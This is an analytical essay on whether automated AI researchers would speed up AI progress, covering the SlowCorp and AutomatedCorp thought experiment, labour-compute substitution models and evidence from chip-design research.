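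Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He thinks AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp should be at least as large, and his best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast.

The upward step changes staff by a factor of 50 and the downward step by a factor of 5, because each extra person adds less in a large company. Greenblatt and Lifland in effect assume a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold change in staff then changes the researchers' contribution by a factor of 3.1 (5^0.7), and the fifty-fold change by a factor of 3.2 (50^0.3). With the fifty-fold change in speed included, each step changes the contribution by a factor of about 150 to 160, before any difference in ability.

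We can compare the guesses of 10 and 20, which don't come from a formula, with the results of the constant-elasticity formula. The table below applies it to these two steps, with equal weights for NormalCorp's labour and compute and no difference in ability.

| ρ | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 77 times slower | 2 times as fast |
| −0.4 | 37 times slower | 4 times as fast |
| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 7 times as fast |
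| 0 | 12 times slower | 13 times as fast |
| 0.61 | 3 times slower | 56 times as fast |

Greenblatt's guesses are closest to the row for ρ = 0, in which labour and compute are neither complements nor substitutes. A sceptic who prefers ρ = −0.4 can agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only four times as fast. This position assumes that labour and compute have about equal weight at NormalCorp rather than at some other company.

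### The slow aliens

Greenblatt and Lifland question that assumption by imagining aliens who have about as much compute as we do but think 50 times slower, and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. An alien company is therefore like SlowCorp, and NormalCorp is roughly what the aliens would hope to get by automating research.

An alien economist who assumes equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 will conclude that no amount of extra labour could make alien research more than 5.7 times as fast. But a human sceptic using the same formula thinks that our own companies are already 37 times as fast as SlowCorp. At least one of them has applied the equal weights at the wrong starting point. Greenblatt and Lifland ask why it should be the alien, since the general reasoning is the same on either planet.

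The alien could avoid her mistake by looking at her own laboratories. If the human sceptic's version of the formula is right, 1% more labour would raise SlowCorp's research effort by 0.88%, and 1% more compute by only 0.12%. An economist who measured this would see that labour was very scarce and predict a speed-up of up to about 210 times. At AutomatedCorp the two percentages are roughly reversed.

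The alien argument works against people who assume equal weights, but it is much weaker against people who have measured what labour and compute contribute today. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such measurements could break the symmetry, but doubt that they can be reliable without experiments that vary the labour.

### Objections to the comparison

A well-run company divides its budget between staff and compute so that an extra dollar would do as much good spent on either. From that balance, a large cut to one of them could hurt even if a large increase would help little. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farmer, who would harvest far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much, because land would run short.

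They reply that AI companies can't pay to make their staff think faster, so the companies have never had to balance speed against compute in their budgets. This is only partly convincing, because a company that gains little from more staff may also gain little from faster staff. But speed isn't subject to the parallelization penalty, so a company that has balanced its headcount against its compute should still value speed more than headcount.

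They also reply that the balance between researchers and compute can't be very delicate. Both have remained useful even though compute in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet made neural networks popular.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that this growth took years, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. If AI research had always been like this, companies would have automated much more of the routine testing and found ways to finish the largest training runs in a day. The commenter thought that a company from such a world would still be slower than today's companies, but couldn't guess by how much.

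This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that SlowCorp would collapse, but it helps the sceptic less than it seems to. Adapting to an unusual mix of labour and compute amounts to raising σ, and in the table above a higher σ makes AutomatedCorp faster as well as making SlowCorp less slow. The commenter agreed that AutomatedCorp would probably adapt easily, since it has so much time to think.

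The hardware in the thought experiment is also unrealistic. Having enough total chip-hours doesn't mean half a billion chips can finish a training run in a week, since the chips have to exchange data and some steps have to follow others. Another commenter suggested giving every company 200,000 chips for 50 years and varying the hours that people work. SlowCorp's staff would then come in for one four-hour session a year. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to get a lot more done than the original, though still much less than AutomatedCorp.

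Greenblatt replied that he had already asked readers to ignore such differences. They could instead imagine that each company has 10 million chips, with SlowCorp's running 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower. This version is closer to what automation would be like, because fast researchers would find their computers slow. A four-day run would feel like 200 days to AutomatedCorp's staff and about two hours to SlowCorp's. But it also brings back the waiting time in the project-time formula, and that waiting time is one of the better reasons to expect an asymmetry.

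A week may be too short for people to start anything. They have to read up on a problem, set up their tools and recover from interruptions, so a year may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same compute, or asking how long it would need to catch up with NormalCorp. They add that 50 years may also be worth more than 50 separate years, but concede that cutting a year to a week is probably harsher than cutting 50 years to one.

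Greenblatt and Lifland also recognize that ability changes differently in the two steps. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps the best and brings everyone else up to their level. If a few people produce most of the important results, the loss may matter more than the gain. They could have made the steps match by giving AutomatedCorp researchers far better than any human, but they wanted to keep to abilities that readers can imagine. A little evidence suggests that raising the average would matter too. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one.

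Some people may believe in the asymmetry because of how they think AI research works. One commenter described an automated workforce as more people with longer to think between experiments, and suspected that the extra thinking would quickly become less useful. The commenter thought researchers learn which ideas are promising mostly by running experiments, so more thinking time with the same number of experiments wouldn't improve their judgment much. Greenblatt and Lifland agree that researchers might eventually reach a point where they already know the best experiments to run, but they see no particular reason to think we are near it.

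### One slow researcher and an abacus

Greenblatt had made a similar argument in an exchange with Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He asked Davidson to imagine a world with as much compute as ours but only one person, Bob, working on AI. Bob is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times slower. If Bob assumed equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up his progress only about sixfold (Greenblatt used a rougher figure of four). That conclusion is absurd, because today's AI companies already make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

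The formula treats labour and compute the same way, so Greenblatt also reversed the example. In this version, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus who performs one operation every ten seconds. By the same reasoning, replacing him with chips that perform a thousand trillion operations a second would make the companies' research only about six times as fast.

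Davidson didn't find the two cases very convincing. Bob couldn't use the chips he already had, so nobody would pay for more of them. In the world with the abacus, another researcher would be nearly worthless. People in both worlds could easily see which input was scarce, so they would have no reason to assume equal weights. Davidson argued that our situation is different because AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. He concluded that neither input is a hard bottleneck today.

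This answers the criticism that Davidson had ignored the starting point. But knowing that companies want both inputs doesn't tell us much about the ceiling on progress. With a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling falls from 316 times today's speed to 1.3 times as the weight on compute rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though both inputs have at least a tenth of the weight throughout that range.

Salaries are also hard to interpret. Another participant pointed out that a company may pay for a famous researcher partly to impress investors, and that even a small speedup can be worth a lot of money if it puts the company slightly ahead of its competitors.

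If ρ is −0.4, the ratio of labour to compute can vary by a factor of about 59,000 while each input keeps at least a tenth of the weight. It wouldn't be much of a coincidence for human researchers to fall within such a wide range. If ρ is −1, the factor is only 81, and the alien argument is much stronger.

### A hundred million times the compute

Greenblatt also made a historical argument. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown a thousandfold, or perhaps ten-thousandfold, but their combined contribution had grown maybe a hundredfold after allowing for parallelization penalties. Compute had therefore grown about a million times more than effective labour.

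If labour and compute are strong complements and have equal weight today, compute must have been extremely scarce in 2012. With a ρ of −0.4, doubling labour that year would have raised research effort by only about 0.2%. The increase would have been about 4% with a ρ of −0.2 and 14% with a ρ of −0.1. Greenblatt doubted that researchers were almost useless at the time of AlexNet.

Moving the point of equal weight to an earlier year doesn't help the sceptic's argument. Suppose labour and compute had equal weight three or four years before the exchange, when companies had about a hundredth of the compute. If labour then stayed the same while compute grew 100-fold, labour would now be the scarcer input. With a ρ of −0.4, more labour could speed up progress by as much as 140 times.

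Greenblatt added that, if the inputs are complements, AI companies should spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. He thought this was very far from what they do. Another participant warned against drawing conclusions from the quantities alone. Chips have become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so companies would buy more of them per researcher even if the two were fairly strong complements. To estimate σ, we need to know how much the number of chips per researcher changed in response to the change in their relative price.

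Davidson found the historical argument compelling. He conceded that anyone who uses this simple formula for AI research should choose a ρ above −0.2, which with equal weights puts the ceiling above 32 times today's speed. A ceiling that high makes it very hard to use the formula to argue that faster researchers would achieve little. But Davidson also saw ways to defend a lower ρ. For example, better tools may have made each researcher more productive, so effective labour grew faster than the headcount.

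### Counting near-frontier experiments

Davidson thought that people who expect a compute bottleneck had a better defence. Perhaps research doesn't depend on the raw amount of compute but on the number of near-frontier experiments, which are large enough, relative to the biggest current models, for their results to carry over. He defined such an experiment as one that uses 1% of the compute of a company's largest training run. Then

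E = 100 · C_total / C_frontier

where E is the number of near-frontier experiments that a company could run, C_total its total compute and C_frontier the compute of its largest run. A company with five times as much compute as its largest run needs could run 500 of them. If its total compute and its largest run both grow 100-fold, it can still run only 500.

Davidson guessed that on this measure the second input, E, had fallen a little over the previous decade, while effective labour had grown perhaps tenfold. If the two had equal weight ten years ago, E has stayed the same since and ρ is −0.4, then a 1% increase in labour would have raised research effort by 0.5% ten years ago and would raise it by about 0.28% today. In this calculation experiments have become more of a bottleneck but researchers are still useful, which seemed roughly realistic to Davidson. Treating E as the second input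 would also explain the spending on chips, because companies need more compute each year just to keep E constant.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ also differ because they use different measures. The high estimate uses raw compute, and the one near zero uses near-frontier experiments.

In his note, Davidson had argued against this defence of the bottleneck view. He wrote that the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, because training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed. This objection isn't decisive, because more labour could have made up for fewer experiments. If E halved while effective labour grew tenfold, research effort would still have risen by about 46% with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights at the start. But that is a small increase for ten years if ideas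 were also getting harder to find.

The slow aliens are still a problem for the near-frontier version. Davidson said its defenders would have to claim that the aliens had no use for more compute, since they couldn't write the code for the experiments they could already run. He found this implausible, because the aliens could let their computers search through possible designs automatically, or run every experiment at full size. Evolution produced human intelligence without researchers, by trial and error on a huge scale. Davidson called the aliens probably the best argument against this version, but he didn't think it was devastating, because a defender could insist that the extra compute would be useless.

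### Making the frontier smaller

Greenblatt replied, more practically, that he didn't see why the size of today's largest run should determine which experiments are informative. AutomatedCorp could plan a smaller final model, which would bring every experiment closer to the frontier. If it cut the planned run by a factor of 1,000, to about 10^25 operations, it could run 1,000 times as many near-frontier experiments with the same compute.

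The strategy would give up the benefit of the larger run, which Greenblatt equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. His figure implies that algorithms become about five times as efficient each year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a slower rate for language models, about threefold a year, which would make the loss over six years. If AutomatedCorp then made progress at 20 times the normal rate, it would make up four years in about two and a half months and six years in under four months. Davidson agreed that the strategy was plausible. It fails if the smaller models are too weak to be useful for testing the ideas that matter.

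Davidson suspected this might be true of some ideas. He doubted that experiments only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could have led anyone to develop models that use tools or reason step by step. Models that small might be too weak to learn either skill, so even thousands of experiments would teach researchers nothing.

Another participant added that researchers have published many ideas that looked good in small tests but did nothing for large models or made them worse. This participant, who had no inside knowledge of an AI company, guessed that companies usually test new training methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale. Sholto Douglas, who works on training large models, similarly said in an interview that researchers never know whether a trend from small runs will continue.

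Greenblatt objected to a strong version of this view, in which only near-frontier results count. It would imply that all algorithmic progress so far is irrelevant to future models with 10 or 100 times the compute, yet companies still use old inventions such as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The other participant accepted that old gains accumulate, and claimed only that finding new ones takes more and more resources.

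Research on past algorithms supports part of each position. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarizes experiments suggesting that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, for the same result in runs of around 10^15 operations, and 28 times less at 10^17. By extrapolation, the saving was about 91-fold at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it.

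Even the smallest of these runs, at 10^15 operations, shows a sixfold advantage for the Transformer. An H100 at full speed performs that many operations in about a second. Someone who tested the Transformer only at that scale would have badly underestimated it but still chosen it, so these runs are weak evidence that researchers need large experiments. Small runs are less reliable for judging ideas that help only at larger scales, or that help in small runs but hurt in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some advances gave minimal benefit or hurt performance until researchers scaled them up. A critic replied that the three largest advances it identified had all begun in tiny models, although later versions probably relied on larger experiments.

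### A ceiling on labour alone

Greenblatt also tried to construct the most defensible version of the view that faster researchers would help only up to a point. In the usual formula, a shortage of either labour or compute limits what the other can do. He suggested dropping the limit that scarce labour places on compute. More compute would then always speed up progress, while more labour would multiply the speed by a factor that eventually stops rising, however much compute there is.

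Greenblatt didn't write down an equation, but a simple one with these features is

progress = K^b · m(L)

m(L) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/L)

where K and L are compute and labour in multiples of today's amounts and b is positive. The factor m(L) is the speed-up from the project-time formula for work that is 90% human, so no amount of labour can make progress more than ten times as fast.

This could happen if companies always did better to run a few large experiments than many small ones, and if there were a limit to how well anyone could design them. The model is consistent with the history since AlexNet, because growth in compute doesn't make labour more or less important. But Greenblatt noticed an odd consequence. In this example, if labour and compute both grow 100-fold, adding any amount of further labour can raise progress by no more than 9%. Davidson found that less strange, since researchers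 may eventually learn nothing about enormous models from tiny experiments. He didn't expect the limit to matter before progress was ten times as fast, though.

The alien argument still applies to this model, because the point at which labour stops helping is a fixed amount of labour, and it remains a coincidence that human researchers are just short of it. Davidson had the same difficulty with his own formula, in which extra research effort becomes less and less useful because only so many experiments can follow one another in a day. He would have had to pick the constants so that moving from the aliens to today's companies brought a large gain and moving beyond today's companies brought a small one. He also doubted the formula because no other science has reached a point where more research was useless. Still, he thought that having to run experiments one after another would slow AI research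 to some extent, and growth in compute is no evidence against that.

### What each side has to accept

Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only a few times faster than NormalCorp can say that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, but few people in the debate seem willing to say this. Otherwise they have to claim that extra labour stops helping not far above the present level, and the most consistent way to do so is to count near-frontier experiments. They then have to accept that slow aliens would gain almost nothing from more chips, that small experiments are a poor guide to large models, and that a company with brilliant, very fast researchers couldn't avoid this problem by training a smaller model.

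Someone who expects a twentyfold gain has to believe that more and better thinking keeps improving how researchers choose and design experiments, far beyond the present level. They also have to believe that small experiments are informative enough for AutomatedCorp to learn much more from the same compute, and that the time each experiment takes won't hold it back. The harm to SlowCorp doesn't establish any of this, since it is also compatible with a small gain.

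The alien argument is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that the ceiling is close, and is weaker evidence for any particular speed-up. It makes a ceiling of two or three times today's speed look unlikely, because human researchers would already have to be close to the most that any researchers could achieve with today's compute.

The two men's views ended up closer than their roles in the exchange suggest. Davidson defended the bottleneck view mainly to find its best form, and he didn't believe even that form. In his own note, he estimates a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, AI improves its own software by as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

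*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that AI software can't keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware if the experiments needed for progress have to grow along with the largest models. It calls it unclear whether the experiments do have to grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise finds the case for a bottleneck suggestive but the net effect uncertain.

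Ho and Whitfill propose two tests. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The other would check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test is expensive because it requires frontier training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Neither test would vary the researchers' speed. A company could come closer to SlowCorp by giving some teams their usual compute but only a few hours a week to think about how to use it.

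## Engineers and computers in chip research

Chip companies provide a much longer record than AI laboratories do of what it takes to keep a technology improving. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold over the same period. The journal version (2020) gives the same figure.

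### What the 18-fold rise measures

Bloom and colleagues took the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment and divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. If such a graduate earns $100,000, a firm that spends $12 million on research staff and $8 million on equipment counts as 200 researchers, although it may employ only 120.

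One good reason to measure effort this way is that it includes the equipment laboratories buy, which a count of researchers would leave out. Another is that if an expanding industry has to hire less able people, it presumably pays them less, so they add less to the total.

But the method doesn't show how much computing the industry used, because computing became so much cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halved every two years relative to wages, and companies always spent the same share of their research budgets on it. An 18-fold rise in measured effort would then mean 18 times as many researchers and more than 50 million times as much computing. So we can't tell from the 18-fold figure how much of the work people did and how much computers did.

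The growth rate of effort follows from the 43 years between 1971 and 2014:

growth rate = (ln 18) / 43 = 2.89 / 43 ≈ 0.067

That is about 6.7% a year. Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%, because the exact rise was slightly more than 18-fold. The figure depends a lot on which research counts as chip research. When they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold, or 4.8% a year. On a broader measure, it rose 26-fold. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its growth is a poor guide to the whole field.

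To get from effort to the difficulty of research, Bloom and colleagues define

research productivity = growth rate of transistor density / research effort

The calculation uses a percentage growth rate because it treats an idea as a proportional improvement. For example, a new material might let engineers fit 5% more transistors on a chip, whether the chip has a thousand or a billion. Density grew at a steady 35% a year (continuously compounded) while effort grew 18-fold, so productivity, which is growth divided by effort, fell 18-fold. If effort is instead raised to the power λ = 0.75, the fall is about 9-fold.

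### What it implies about slower engineers

The finding supports Jones's case against the growth models of the early 1990s. If those models had been right about chips, Moore's law would have become 18 times faster.

A steady trend alongside rising effort does not show that the industry needed all this effort, or that engineers at half speed would have made half the progress. The definition above does imply half the progress if productivity stays the same. With half the effort in 2014, density would have grown 17.5% a year and doubled every four years. But the trend would also fit a world in which effort made no difference, chips improved at a steady rate regardless, and the industry wasted most of its money.

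I don't know of a clean way to rule out that reading with these data alone, but it is hard to believe. Bloom and colleagues note that chip companies often treated the doubling of density as a target. If so, they would have raised spending whenever the next doubling looked difficult, which would explain both the steady progress and the rising cost. Competition could have led them to overspend somewhat, but it is unlikely that dozens of companies kept increasing their research budgets for four decades without getting anything for it.

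If engineers became slightly slower, companies might hire more of them to meet the target of doubling density on time, so their costs would rise but the trend would not change. They could not hire enough engineers to offset a fifty-fold slowdown. With the narrowest measure of effort, the delay under Jones's equation would be about 80 years instead of 58.

### From a design to a working chip

A new generation of chips requires both process engineers, who work out how to make smaller transistors, and design engineers, who decide how to use them. Moore's law, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, depends mostly on the process engineers, but most of the available evidence about computers in chip research concerns design.

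| Step | People | Computers | Time that is hard to shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Decide what the chip should do and describe its logic | Turn the description into circuits | Very little |
| Verification | Write tests and trace faults | Simulate the chip running the tests | Long simulations |
| Layout | Plan the chip and fix trouble spots | Place the components and route the wires | Runs of hours or days |
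| Masks | Set the rules and check the result | Correct the patterns | Hours to draw each mask |
| Process development | Choose materials, structures and machine settings | Simulate the physics and analyse measurements | Repeated trips through the factory |
| Test wafers | Work out why circuits fail | Run the machines and sort the test data | Weeks or months per trip |

Chip design can occupy many people for years. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the economics of chip factories, quotes the economists Brown and Linden on Intel's Pentium 4 processor, which had 42 million transistors and kept hundreds of engineers busy for five years. They can have spent very little of that time waiting for computers. Intel's design engineers submit more than 273 million computing jobs a week, according to Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput*, but each job takes between a few seconds and several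 days. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software that engineers use to design chips.) Nobody could read the results of that many jobs, so other programs must filter most of them.

Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. The features are so small that light blurs them, and a mask with the intended pattern would print the wrong shape. Computers therefore calculate a distorted pattern that prints correctly. This is the clearest case in chip-making of work that only computers can do, because no number of people could do it by hand for billions of features.

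The longest unavoidable wait comes when the design reaches the factory. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, goes through hundreds of steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that this took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Wafers spend some of that time queueing, and a company can move urgent test wafers to the front of the queue, but it can't skip the steps.

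Suppose a test wafer takes 16 weeks and engineers then need four weeks to find out what went wrong and choose new settings, so each round takes 20 weeks. If the engineers were 50 times slower, a round would take 216 weeks, or more than four years. If they were 50 times faster, a round would still take just over 16 weeks, only about 1.24 times as fast as before. They could send off new wafers every week without waiting for the last batch, and try many variants at once, but some choices have to wait for a result.

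Ability may matter more than speed in chip research, because engineers who make fewer mistakes send fewer versions of a chip to the factory. In the survey for *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips reported that the first version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells chip-design software and has run the survey with Wilson Research Group for many years.

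Suppose a chip needs 18 months of design, four months for each trip through the factory and two months for each round of corrections. If it works at the third attempt, the project takes 34 months. If it works at the first, the project takes 22 months and spends eight fewer months in the factory, even though each trip takes just as long. Waiting time in chip development therefore depends partly on how good the engineers are, and a less able workforce would spend more time waiting as well as more time working.

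### Have computers replaced the engineers?

Around 2000, chip companies warned in their joint technology roadmaps that the number of transistors on a chip was growing about 58% a year, while the number that one designer could handle was growing about 21% a year. After ten years at these rates, a chip would have 97 times as many transistors and a designer could handle less than seven times as many, so a company would need 14 times as many designers for each chip.

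On the average chip project, the number of design engineers grew 2.7% a year from 2007 to 2022 and the number of verification engineers grew 6.2% a year, according to Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*. By 2022 there was about one verification engineer for each design engineer. These figures imply that the two groups together grew a little under twofold in 15 years. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip that kept up with Moore's law would have grown about 180-fold.

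This comparison overstates how much engineers and their software improved. The average chip in the survey didn't keep up with Moore's law, and many of the additional transistors on a modern chip are in memory cells or processor cores that engineers designed once and repeated, or in blocks reused from an earlier product. Even so, people can't have become 180 times better at designing chips in 15 years by thinking harder, so much of the gain must have come from software and the computers that run it.

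Engineers moved to the work that was hardest to automate. In 2022, design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification, which means checking the design. If we add the verification engineers, verification took about three-quarters of all engineering time on an average project. Siemens found that five verification engineers for each design engineer was not unusual on processor projects. Verification engineers spent more of their time on debugging than on any other task.

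Brown and Linden saw the same pattern earlier. They reported that validation hours per million transistors had grown 90%, compared with 52% for layout and 17% for logic design, and attributed the difference largely to the automation of design. Rising hours per transistor are hard to reconcile with the rising productivity in the roadmaps, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the ranking fits the later surveys.

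A faster computer can run more tests, but engineers have to decide what the chip should do and work out why it behaves differently. More tests also find more faults for engineers to fix. Computers and engineers therefore look like complements, at least in verification.

### Intel's computers

Intel has published more than most companies about the computers its engineers use. Slides from its IT department show that demand for design computing, which Intel measured in processing capacity, grew about 34% a year over the ten years to 2019, or nearly 19-fold in total. In a later paper on its data centres, Intel expected its total need for computing capacity to keep growing by 30–40% a year or more.

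The number of servers is a poor guide to this growth. AIwire's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013) described a period when Intel's design clusters gained capacity while the number of servers fell, because each new server did much more work. More recently the number has risen too. Intel had about 403,000 servers and 124,000 employees (Intel, 2024), about 430,000 servers and 100,000 employees a year later (Intel, 2025), and more than 464,000 servers by November 2025 (Intel's data centre strategy, 2025).

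Servers per employee at Intel rose by about a third between the two annual reports. This is weak evidence that computers were replacing people, because Intel was cutting costs across the company and most of its employees don't design chips. The growth in design computing is better evidence, since it lasted ten years and didn't result from layoffs.

We can use it for a rough estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between engineers and computing. If computing grows 34% a year and engineers on a project grow about 4%, computing per engineer grows about 29% a year, or 0.25 in logarithms. To get σ, we compare this with the change in relative price:

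σ = growth of ln(computing per engineer) / fall in ln(price of computing relative to wages)

If that relative price halved every two years, it fell by 0.35 log points a year and σ is about 0.7, which makes engineers and computers complements. If it halved every three years, σ is about 1.1, which makes them substitutes. The result therefore depends on modest differences in how fast the price fell, which has not been measured.

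A worse problem is that the estimate assumes companies bought more computing only because it became cheaper, when they also needed more because their chips became more complex. This added need would make σ look higher than it is. The figures for engineers also come from a survey of the whole industry, while those for computing cover only Intel. I would conclude only that the data on design computing don't support a very low σ, such as 0.3, or a very high one.

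Computers have both replaced people at drawing layouts and made the remaining engineers far more productive. The industry used the gain to build much more complicated chips with somewhat larger teams. This doesn't suggest that engineers stopped mattering. Half as many engineers could probably also have designed a chip with 180 times the transistors, but it would have been simpler or less reliable.

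### Do faster computers speed up chip research in proportion?

Some people who know the industry think that computing power matters far more than this. The claim came up in reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which tested the objection that better chips already speed up chip progress. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers either computers from 1998 or sealed ones from 2018, and guessed that the pace would hardly change. A doubling that normally took 18 months might take 19 with the old machines and 17 with the new ones.

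Ten years of progress at that rate makes computers about a hundred times more powerful. Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that progress has an elasticity of about 0.01 with respect to computing power:

ln(19/18) / ln(100) ≈ 0.012

Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, disagreed. He said that more computing power speeds up progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that the multiplier isn't small. That suggests an elasticity near 1, almost a hundred times Yudkowsky's.

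Harris gave two examples. The slowest paths through a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them with physical simulations. Better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins, but computing power usually limits how good the simulations can be. Harris also described a colleague who connected a scanning electron microscope to his own software to watch a chip while it ran. This let him find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. This second example seems to me as much about an ingenious engineer as about a fast computer. Harris concluded that progress often depends on how quickly people can try out new computer tools.

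A linear relationship, taken literally over Yudkowsky's hundredfold range, would turn 18 months into 150 years. Harris presumably meant smaller changes, and he ended by saying he didn't really know what difference the computers would make.

Another participant in a later discussion objected that the claim didn't fit the history of processors. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor carries out its steps, stopped growing exponentially in the 2000s. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* found that microprocessor performance improved much more slowly after the late 1990s. If chip research depended on the speed of a single processor, it should have slowed sharply at the same time. If it could use many processors in parallel, Intel could have bought more of them and got ahead of Moore's law.

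Harris answered the second half of this by saying that few people can write software that runs well on many processors, and that changing such software is harder still. But companies did make the transition for at least some of the work. Slides by Intel (2009) describe spreading the computation for mask corrections over many parallel jobs. Companies also pay for much of their software by the number of processor cores that run it, which is partly why Intel recommends processors with high performance per core. Doubling the number of cores can therefore cost more than doubling their speed, and achieve less.

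Intel's own growth in computing is a more direct test. If progress rose nearly in proportion to computing, it would have been almost 19 times faster by 2019, other things being equal, but it did not speed up. The claim can hold only if each generation needed so much more computing that the 19-fold increase was barely enough to sustain progress.

This is plausible for design. A chip with twice as many transistors takes at least about twice as much computing to simulate, and under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip grows about 41% a year, slightly faster than Intel's computing grew. Much of the new computing would then have gone into keeping up with larger chips. If so, an engineer with ten-year-old computers would have serious trouble. An engineer with computers from ten years in the future would gain less than the first would lose, because people would still have to interpret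 the tests and wafers would still take months to make.

Yudkowsky replied to the first point that Intel could link many old computers together at little cost. That may have been reasonable in 2008, but it looks much less so now. If ten-year-old servers had a tenth of the capacity of those Intel used in 2024, Intel would need more than four million of them to do the same work.

The true elasticity is therefore probably far above 0.01 for losses of computing power and well below 1 for gains. The one published figure for gains comes from Intel's IT department, which runs the computers. It credits Intel's IT infrastructure with cutting 19 weeks from the part of a design project that comes before manufacturing. If that part would otherwise take two years, the cut makes it about 1.2 times as fast.

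Harris's claim also has less to do with slower researchers than it may seem. Even if doubling computing power doubled the rate of progress, doubling the engineers' speed might help as much or more. One participant supposed that each year's chips needed a month of computer time and that people took up the rest of the year. Eliminating the human time would then make progress 12 times as fast.

### AI tools for chip design

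AI could eliminate some of that human time, and most engineers who verify chips now use it. In the survey for Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across verification. They used it most for debugging, writing tests and analysing how much of a design the tests had covered. Verification engineers spend most of their time debugging, so a real gain there would save substantial time.

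The survey doesn't show how large the gain is. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but these are their own impressions. The survey also defined AI very broadly, including optimization methods that companies have used for years. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification still took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

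First versions of chips succeeded less often in 2026 than in 2024, although AI use was widespread by then. This doesn't show that AI made things worse, because chips also contained more processors and software, and safety and security requirements had grown. Siemens warns against choosing any single explanation. Comparisons with surveys before 2024 are even less reliable because the organizers changed how they recruited participants, as Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains. Still, these figures show no sign that AI tools have already shortened chip projects.

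In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming generation of the chip. This is an achievement because the circuit had already been heavily optimized, but the result doesn't show whether the chip was finished any sooner.

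The best-known claim about speed has been disputed for years. In *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers described an AI system that learned to place the large blocks of a chip. They said its layouts took under six hours and were at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later tried to reproduce the method and found that older optimization methods and commercial software generally did better. The Google researchers replied that the test was unfair because the critics had left out the system's initial training on other chips and used much less computing power.

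I can't settle who is right, and much of Google's evidence comes from chips that outsiders can't examine. The reply is also relevant to how labour and compute combine. If the method works only with a lot of training and computing power, it replaces layout engineers' time with compute, and its value depends on how scarce each is. The older methods that did well in the San Diego tests also replace human time with compute.

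By Amdahl's law, if placing the blocks takes 5% of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the project only about 1.05 times as fast. Faster placement would help more if engineers used the saved time to try many different plans for the chip, which they couldn't do if each plan took months. The gain would then be a better chip, though not necessarily an earlier one.

### Less compute for everyone else

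Slower chip engineers would eventually leave every other field with less compute, but not immediately. Next year's chips are already nearly finished, and a processor that takes five years to design will still have most of its planned features even if its designers slow down near the end. AI researchers who kept their normal speed might hardly notice the change at first.

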